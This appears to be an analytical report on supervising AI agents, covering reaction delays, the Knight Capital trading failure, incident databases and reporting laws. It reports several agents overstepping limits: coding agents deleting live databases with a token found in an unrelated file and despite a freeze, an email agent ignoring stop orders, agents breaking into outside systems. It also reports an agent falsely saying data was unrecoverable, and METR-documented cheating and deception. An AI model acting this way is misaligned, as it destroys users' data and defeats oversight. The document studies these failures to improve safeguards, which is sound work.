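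Five days later Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storms, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. The company lost fares, but it decided while its cars could still drive away. In December 2025 it had waited almost an hour after requests surged.

### One supervisor and many AI agents

Someone who supervises AI agents can face the same surge. Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, and each needs a two-minute answer once an hour. That is 40 minutes of work an hour, which is manageable if the requests are spread out. But if a shared password expires and all 20 agents stop at once, the last one waits 38 minutes before the supervisor looks at it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents together. They also warn against treating an available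 takeover button as proof of effective control.

Supervisors may also have to check work that no agent has asked them about. If an agent gets a share *a* of its tasks right, the target is *r*, and a reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of the errors in the work they read, then the share of tasks they must review, picked at random, is

(*r* − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) × *c*).

For a target of 99%, this gives the following figures.

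| Tasks the agent gets right alone | Share to review if the reviewer catches every error | Share to review if the reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | target out of reach |
| 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% | 80% | 89% |
| 98% | 50% | 56% |

The first row matters because agents' ability is often measured by their time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Zhu and Cai point out that the time horizon is not how long an agent can safely be left unattended. An agent would need almost complete review to reach a 99% success rate on tasks at the limit of its horizon.

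Even the better agents in the table need a lot of staff. Suppose 100 agents that are right 95% of the time each finish one task an hour, and each review takes six minutes. Perfect reviewers would have to check 80% of the tasks, which is full-time work for eight people.

Agents could reduce the need for random review by asking for help on the right tasks, as Waymo's cars are meant to. But only 31% of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs contained a warning. If the agents in the example flagged that share of their errors and a person fixed every one, reviewers would still have to check 71% of the remaining tasks. The share to check may be lower in practice, because a study of failed runs leaves out those in which a warning led to a successful repair. If agents flagged 80% of their errors, no random review would be necessary.

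An agent can usually wait more safely than a car in a junction, but pausing it can leave a customer without a reply or a database half changed. Restarting it is also risky because, as Wang and colleagues note, a restored agent in current frameworks may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. In their sample, returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

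The number of agents one person supervises should therefore depend partly on how long each agent can safely wait, at least where someone could reply before the harm is complete. A person who spends two minutes an hour on each agent could handle 30, judging by average workload. If every agent must get an answer within ten minutes, even when they all ask at once, the limit is five.

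## Losses faster than people can react, at Knight Capital and with coding agents

A supervisor with only one system to watch can still be too slow. On August 1, 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions in shares within about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the morning's events (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

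### One server out of eight

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges without human approval. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to launch on August 1. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on an older function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this count to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

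Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was complete.

The first signs were 97 emails that Knight's systems sent to a group of staff, starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails included the router's name and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

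After the market opened at 9:30, the router responded to 212 customer orders by sending out millions of its own. It traded 397 million shares, averaging about 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing happened when the account passed its limit, because Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

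Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers on which it was working correctly. It was reasonable to suspect new software on its first day, but removing it left those servers with Power Peg too, and the router sent even more orders.

Knight's staff noticed something wrong almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing it, although the case is a standard example of machines acting faster than people can react. People can disconnect a machine without knowing what is wrong with it. Enbridge's control room staff made a similar mistake when they kept pumping while they discussed the cause of the alarms.

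### What each minute cost

When a system does harm at a steady rate,

loss = rate of loss × (detection delay + decision delay + stopping delay).

Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute. If it had lost money at a constant rate, stopping earlier would have had these results.

| Time until the router stops | Loss | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | none |
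| 30 minutes | $307 million | $153 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |

Knight would have lost about $307 million in the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows for assessing a severe alert. Even a team that reacted within a minute, which is very fast for people facing an unfamiliar fault, would have lost $10 million.

Knight probably lost money more slowly than average in the first minutes, because removing the new code made the problem worse. Suppose staff removed it after 20 minutes and the rate of loss then rose eightfold (the SEC's order gives neither figure). A stop after ten minutes would then have limited the loss to about $21 million. Knight also realised the loss on positions it still held when the orders stopped, so the figure per minute is only an average.

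### Databases deleted in a single command

The formula does not work for harm that happens all at once. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company's cloud host. The command took nine seconds to delete a storage volume that held both the live data and its backups.

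Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then there was nothing left to stop. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company has since restored all the customer's data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, but the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but Railway's setup process failed to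 make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could delete anything in the account.

Railway had received an earlier warning in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum in which a customer reported losing a volume on April 13 through the same command. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website's dashboard.

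Nobody had time to intervene at Replit either. In July 2025 the company's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit's software could not enforce a freeze, and the agent was doing development work directly on the live database. Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete, as Wang and colleagues note in their study of 695 incidents.

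The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. The Stack dismisses the affair as a storm in a teacup, partly because Lemkin had at first believed the agent. That is fair about the eventual damage, but the agent's false statement could easily have made a recoverable loss permanent.

Both agents also wrote what their users called confessions. These show little about why the agents acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not it is true. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's agent as saying that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", but SaaStr says the project was nine days old.

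### The agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, saw what her agent was doing and told it to stop, but it carried on. She was using OpenClaw, which runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In a February 2026 post that Willison reproduces, she says she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to.

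*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the agent's record, and the summary left out her instruction. The test inbox had apparently never been large enough to trigger a summary, so the weeks of testing gave little evidence about the real task.

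A screenshot shows the messages she sent from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail, and she ran to the computer to stop it by hand.

Yue noticed the problem and decided to act within about a minute. Stopping the agent then took at least two more minutes, plus the time she needed to reach the machine. It is unclear how much she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it attempted to delete emails. One of the commands refers to putting mail in the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of it.

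OpenClaw users could already end a run by sending "/stop" as a separate message, according to *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to OpenClaw's code and instructions. The gateway, the part of the software that passes messages to the agent, handles such commands itself, so stopping the run does not depend on the agent obeying. Yue's phrases were apparently not on the gateway's list, so it treated them as ordinary conversation.

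Within days of her post, a release added several stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of her orders are now on the list in OpenClaw's documentation. But the whole message must still match a listed phrase, so "please stop" works and "please stop deleting my email" presumably does not. With looser matching, a request to remind someone about a bus stop could end the agent's work.

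### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services went down after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the report.

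Amazon disputes this description. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or through manual action. It calls the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and says it affected only a cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

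Employees gave a similar account of the permissions, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. They said that Amazon's AI tools receive the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon's explanation is partly convincing, because narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whoever proposed it. But it doesn't settle whether an engineer working without Kiro would have chosen to delete the environment.

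### Which delay was decisive

| Case | When a person first noticed | Decisive delay | Could a faster reaction have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | At the market opening | Decision, while staff looked for the cause | Yes, by about $10 million a minute |
| PocketOS | After the deletion | Detection, because one command did all the damage | No |
| Replit | After the deletion | Detection, for the same reason | No, but a backup reversed the damage |
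| OpenClaw | While the agent was deleting email | Stopping, because her messages did not end the run | Only by reaching the computer sooner |
| Amazon's Kiro | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |

PocketOS had almost no time between the deviation and the harm, so no supervisor could have met the timing condition given at the start by paying closer attention. Knight and Yue had time to intervene, and in both cases a stop that took effect at once would have prevented most of the damage.

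Crane, Lemkin and Yue had all given their agents written safety rules. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. The cases support his conclusion, since each agent had the access it needed to do what its user did not want.

### Limits that act without a person

An automatic limit removes the human part of the delay. Knight's faulty trades left it with $6.65 billion in positions, counting purchases and short sales together, and it lost about 6.9% of that total. If the positions had grown evenly, a limit that blocked orders would have worked as follows.

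| Limit on the account | Time until trading stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |

Knight could have set the limit 50 times higher and still avoided about 98% of the loss. The limit would also have had to count orders already on their way to the market, which Knight's position limits did not do.

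Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required brokers in the US to have controls that block orders above preset capital limits. Firms choose their own limits, but the rule is still much more specific than the AI Act's requirement that people be able to intervene. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it broke the rule, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under it. The company clearly knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups automatically shut down some strategies when their losses exceeded a limit.

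Limits can also miss faults. Knight required each order's price to be within 9.5% of the market price, but this limit did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. It also checked prices, while the fault was in the number of orders. Comparing the shares the router traded with the shares customers had asked for would have caught the fault directly. This check should produce very few false alarms, since the router had no good reason to keep trading after it had filled an order.

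Designers can also limit the speed of a system instead of the total. If OpenClaw had been limited to deleting ten emails a minute, it would have deleted about 20 between Yue's first order to stop and her last. The same limit would also slow legitimate work, so clearing 10,000 old emails would take almost 17 hours.

### Delays and backups

No numerical limit would have helped PocketOS, because a mistaken command to delete a database looks exactly like an intended one. Railway responded by delaying deletions. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through its programming interface now take effect after 48 hours, as they already did on the dashboard, and the user can cancel them until then. Abdelwahab describes the aim as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

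The delay inconveniences people who meant to delete something. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot tells a customer that nobody, including staff, can shorten the 48 hours. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw a volume still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it, a mistake an agent could easily make too.

A delay also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Railway emails a restoration link when it schedules a deletion, but a 48-hour delay that begins on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday, so the data may be gone before anyone returns to the office and reads the email. Longer delays are safer but keep unwanted data for longer, which is a drawback if it was deleted for privacy reasons. Some work can't be delayed at all. For example, a broker that held its customers' orders for even an hour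 would soon lose those customers.

An alternative is to let the action happen and make it reversible. Backups do this for databases, but they take up storage and must be tested to confirm they can be restored. Restoring a backup also loses any changes made since it was taken, so with daily backups a failure at a random moment loses half a day of data on average. The loss can be much larger, as with PocketOS, whose copy was three months old. Replit now lets users restore a live database to a chosen moment, which reduces the loss.

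Restoring data does not reverse everything that happened in the meantime. Railway recovered PocketOS's database, but the rental firms had already spent a Saturday working without their records. Knight could not cancel its trades by restoring a server either, because it had made them with other investors.

### Permissions and confirmation

The most reliable way to prevent a harmful action is to make it impossible for the agent. Replit announced within days that it would separate live databases from development databases. Replit says its agent now reads live data for most apps through a copy that it cannot change. At PocketOS, the deletion would have failed if the token had only been able to manage web addresses, which was all Crane had wanted it for.

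Narrow permissions take time to set up, so people in a hurry tend to choose broad ones. An agent with too few permissions also stops more often to ask for help, which can bring back the approval fatigue described earlier. Restricting an agent's own account is not enough if the agent can reach other credentials. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task.

Crane also wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot give by itself. Asking the user to type "DELETE" would not be enough, since an agent can type it too. The request would have to go to a person through a separate channel, such as a text message to a phone the agent cannot access. This is human-in-the-loop oversight, and it should cause little fatigue as long as only a small number of actions require it.

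Permissions and confirmations also don't help when a person follows an agent's bad advice. In a separate statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon says that one outage involved an engineer who acted on inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal page.

### A stop that does not need the agent

Yue's messages went to the agent that was causing the problem, so stopping it depended on whether it followed them. A better way to stop an agent is through something it does not control, for example by ending its process, cutting its network connection or cancelling its credentials. Users need to be able to do this from wherever they supervise the agent, which in Yue's case was a phone. They also need to know the exact command before an emergency, and the easiest way to learn it is to practise on a harmless task.

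Like the pauses discussed in the previous section, an abrupt stop can leave work half done. It also cannot cancel a command that another company's computers have already accepted. Stopping the agent at PocketOS one second after it sent the request would probably have made no difference.

### When automatic stops misfire

The main objection to this automation is that it will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, builds security agents that investigate threats. He told Goldman that a wrong decision either lets an attacker in or blocks legitimate customers, which loses a lot of revenue. Uber restricted its test car's emergency braking because of the same worry.

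The objection would have been weak at Knight. If a false stop cost $1 million and a malfunction like the one in August 2012 happened once every ten years (both figures are invented), a limit of $100 million would have paid for itself even with 45 false stops a year. There would probably have been far fewer, because the malfunction was so much larger than ordinary trading. The objection is stronger where normal and faulty behaviour overlap more, as they do for Vootkuri's agents.

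The choice of automatic response matters as much as the limit. Many software teams have their systems return to the previous version when a new release malfunctions, which is usually sensible. At Knight, that would have put Power Peg back on all eight servers, as the staff did by hand on seven. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, though it would have left customers' orders unfilled and Knight holding whatever it had already bought and sold short. Somebody would still have had to decide how to get rid of those positions, but the router would no longer have been adding thousands of trades to them every few seconds.

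## What the public record of AI incidents can show

Most of the failures described so far are known only because somebody noticed them and published an account. Counting incidents in public databases is one way to find out whether similar failures happen elsewhere. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this with 695 incidents involving AI agents.

### How the researchers selected and coded 695 incidents

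The researchers started with two collections that draw mostly on press reports, as they stood on June 17, 2026. The AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, had 2,249 records, and the AI Incident Database had 1,505. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records with the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against their sources. They excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

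The researchers checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had skipped, and 23 qualified. That suggests the search missed about 230 incidents in total, so the 695 are probably about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

The researchers coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while people delegated the task, approved proposals or observed. This group is broader than human-on-the-loop oversight, since some of its agents waited for approval. The researchers then assigned each incident to one or more of 12 kinds of failure, four of which bear directly on supervision.

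| Kind of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The agent's behaviour drifted over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |

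Late intervention fits the prediction best, appearing in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1.3% of the others. Drift is less common in high-autonomy incidents (5%) than in low-autonomy ones (9%), but many of the low-autonomy cases have little to do with supervising an agent. One involves Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages within 16 hours of its release in 2016.

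The 152 unnoticed errors also vary in kind. One is Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department, which contained invented references. Another is a faulty access check written by a coding agent from the company Lovable. More than 170 apps went live with this check, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

None of the 12 kinds covers uncertainty about when to intervene, so the study cannot test that prediction. Press reports rarely describe what supervisors discussed before deciding to let a system continue.

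### What the databases leave out

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people reported rather than how often failures occur, and they draw no conclusions from differences in size. Even the contrast in late intervention could partly reflect which stories journalists find interesting. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from recent years, when agents were more capable.

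Neither database has fields for how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. The researchers had to work out the level of autonomy from the linked reports.

In the AI Incident Database, the summary and editor's notes for the Hugging Face breach (*Incident 1604*) begin in early July 2026, so they omit the sighting in May and the alert of June 27. Someone who read only the summary and notes could easily attribute the whole failure to poor detection.

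The two databases also overlap little. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. This overlap can be used to estimate the total number of such incidents, as ecologists do with animal populations. AIAAIC listed six of the other database's 16 incidents, or 38%. If it listed the same share of all such incidents, the total would be about 53, whereas the two databases together list 30.

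This estimate is rough. Both databases rely on the same news coverage, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, but matching by title can miss shared incidents and make it too high. The estimate also cannot include failures that never became public. An editor at the AI Incident Database (2026) says its entries are always a fraction of what happens, and has been searching Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed.

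### What METR and Reddit users can see

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions. AI companies shared two of them privately. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. The remaining 24 come from public documents, including 21 from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how often its models misbehave.

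METR could read full transcripts from its own tests, which makes deception easier to find. It found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be on the list, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

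Reddit users describe failures that are too small for the news. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts (2.7%) that described an agent carrying out a task in a way the user had not wanted. The most common complaint was that the agent kept running without making progress. The 2.7% is not a failure rate, because many posts do not describe a task at all. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

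The researchers then asked 73 experienced users which of these failures they had encountered. Each person considered five of the 23 kinds. The share of users who had encountered a failure had almost no correlation with how often it appeared on Reddit. Of the 16 people asked about excessive praise or apology from an agent, 13 had experienced it, but nobody mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

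Participants also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. But some were rating failures they had only imagined, and people who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice. Participants also couldn't report failures they had missed. Only five of 17 said an agent had bypassed a security control, which could mean that such bypasses are fairly uncommon or that users seldom see them.

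| Source | What it can see | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Publicly reported harm in many industries, including harm to people who never used the agent | Failures that organisations caught privately or never noticed |
| METR | What agents did and wrote, including attempts to deceive | Most use outside AI companies, and what those companies did not share |
| Mittal and colleagues | Everyday failures that annoy users | Failures that users did not notice, and much work other than coding |

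### What a clean record is worth

The absence of documented incidents is weak evidence of safety if there have been few deployments or if most failures would not have become known.

Suppose that *n* deployments are independent and each has a probability *p* of failing. The chance that none fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

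(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 1,000 deployments without a failure, the limit is 0.3%.

This assumes that every failure comes to light. If people find and report only a share *r* of failures, the chance that a deployment produces a reported failure is *rp*, and the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*rn*).

| Share of failures found and reported | Upper limit after 1,000 deployments with no reported failure |
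|---|---|
| All | 0.3% |
| Half | 0.6% |
| One in 10 | 3% |
| One in 100 | 30% |

At a failure rate of 3%, about 30 of the 1,000 deployments would have failed. If each failure has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there is still a one-in-20 chance that none of them has.

*r* is lower for drift than for sudden failures because drift is harder to notice. The owner of a deleted database will usually find out within days, but a shop owner may never learn that an agent has been giving slightly larger discounts every month. If half of all sudden failures become known but only 5% of drift does, the same 1,000 deployments with no known failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.6% for sudden failures and 6% for drift.

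The same problem affects comparisons between recorded failures. Wang and colleagues found 13 high-autonomy incidents with drift and 54 in which nobody could intervene in time. If incidents with drift are only a quarter as likely to become public as the others, the two kinds are about equally common.

Deployments are often not independent either. A thousand copies of one agent with the same instructions may share the same weakness. If they fall into 50 groups whose members always fail together, *n* is 50, and the limit is 6% even if every failure becomes known.

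The share of incidents that are reported can be very low for a time. When Wang and colleagues copied the databases in June 2026, Anthropic had not yet discovered that its agents had broken into outside systems in January and April. The public record that month therefore showed no such case, even though these break-ins had already happened.

### When publicity exaggerates

Publicity can also make rare failures look common. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Hugging Face breach, with 12 reports linked to it. Counting reports would therefore include the breach 12 times, and counting the agents that took part would give about 700. But counting entries can understate the number of failures, because the database groups later cases with the same system, causes and harms under the first case's entry.

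One disclosure can also prompt people to look for more. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its old tests, so a chart of disclosures would show a surge that summer even though some of the incidents were months old.

Even complete reporting of failures can mislead if nobody knows how many tasks went well. Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks a year and one in a million causes a newsworthy failure. Newspapers could then report roughly two failures a week, and readers might reasonably think that agents fail all the time. In Anthropic's first scan, too, the break-ins were serious but only a tiny share of runs were affected.

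### Settings without a large public case

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and there still seems to be no comparable public case of an AI agent in ordinary use drifting slowly until it caused serious harm. Wang and colleagues' main example of drift at high autonomy is only the newsroom vending machine.

The incidents the researchers studied mostly involve software, so they provide little evidence about AI agents that control robots. The researchers also left out failures that happen entirely between agents. None of the incidents involved agents acting for people with conflicting interests, such as a buyer and a seller.

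Incidents in business administration are probably underreported too. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations. A company whose agent had been slightly overpaying suppliers for months would have little reason to announce it. Wang and colleagues do include a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records, but somebody had tricked that agent with a request that looked like routine administration.

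The lack of a major public incident in these settings is weak evidence that agents are safe there, because nobody has published the number of deployments and probably only a small share of failures become public.

### What reporting duties would add

The reporting share *r* is the share of failures that a company notices multiplied by the share of those that it reports. A reporting duty mainly affects the second share. If companies notice 20% of failures and report half of those, *r* is 10%. If a law made them report everything they noticed, *r* would rise to 20%, and the limit for 1,000 clean deployments would fall from 3% to 1.5%. Lowering the limit further would require better monitoring.

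Current US duties are much narrower than that. The US has no general requirement to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than $1 billion in damage (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

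Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face breach met every part of that definition. A California official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena object that companies may need to investigate an incident to establish whether it qualifies, although reporting is meant to produce that kind of information.

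Researchers may not see the reports that companies do file. Starting in January 2027, New York will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but it exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California's law, as published on CounselStack, has a similar exemption. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it keeps the individual reports out of public databases.

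The European Union requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies two gaps in these rules. They set no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour that causes no concrete harm, and they apply only once a model is on the market. OpenAI nevertheless notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

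OpenAI has asked California to extend its AI law to models in training or evaluation. According to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the extension to cover only conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That might not include the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

US federal guidance from October 2026 is broader. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a "control incident" under the guidance occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses. The agents' activity in May and June would probably have qualified, but following the guidance is voluntary.

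Faster reporting does little when detection is slow. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting at detection would have shortened the delay of more than two months by days at most.

Arnold and Llerena say that existing state laws require incident reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary. They want reports to include how long the company took to detect the incident and then to bring it under control, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. If companies also reported when they decided to intervene, investigators could distinguish slow detection from slow decisions. With the number of comparable runs, they could also estimate a failure rate.

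METR wants companies to open the worst incidents to independent investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers would be able to run the models involved and search training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would suit only a few incidents.

A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm regulators, since METR alone found more than 100 cases of cheating in its tests. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise less urgent incidents in periodic reports. These reports could also state how many runs had no incident, which news reports almost never do.
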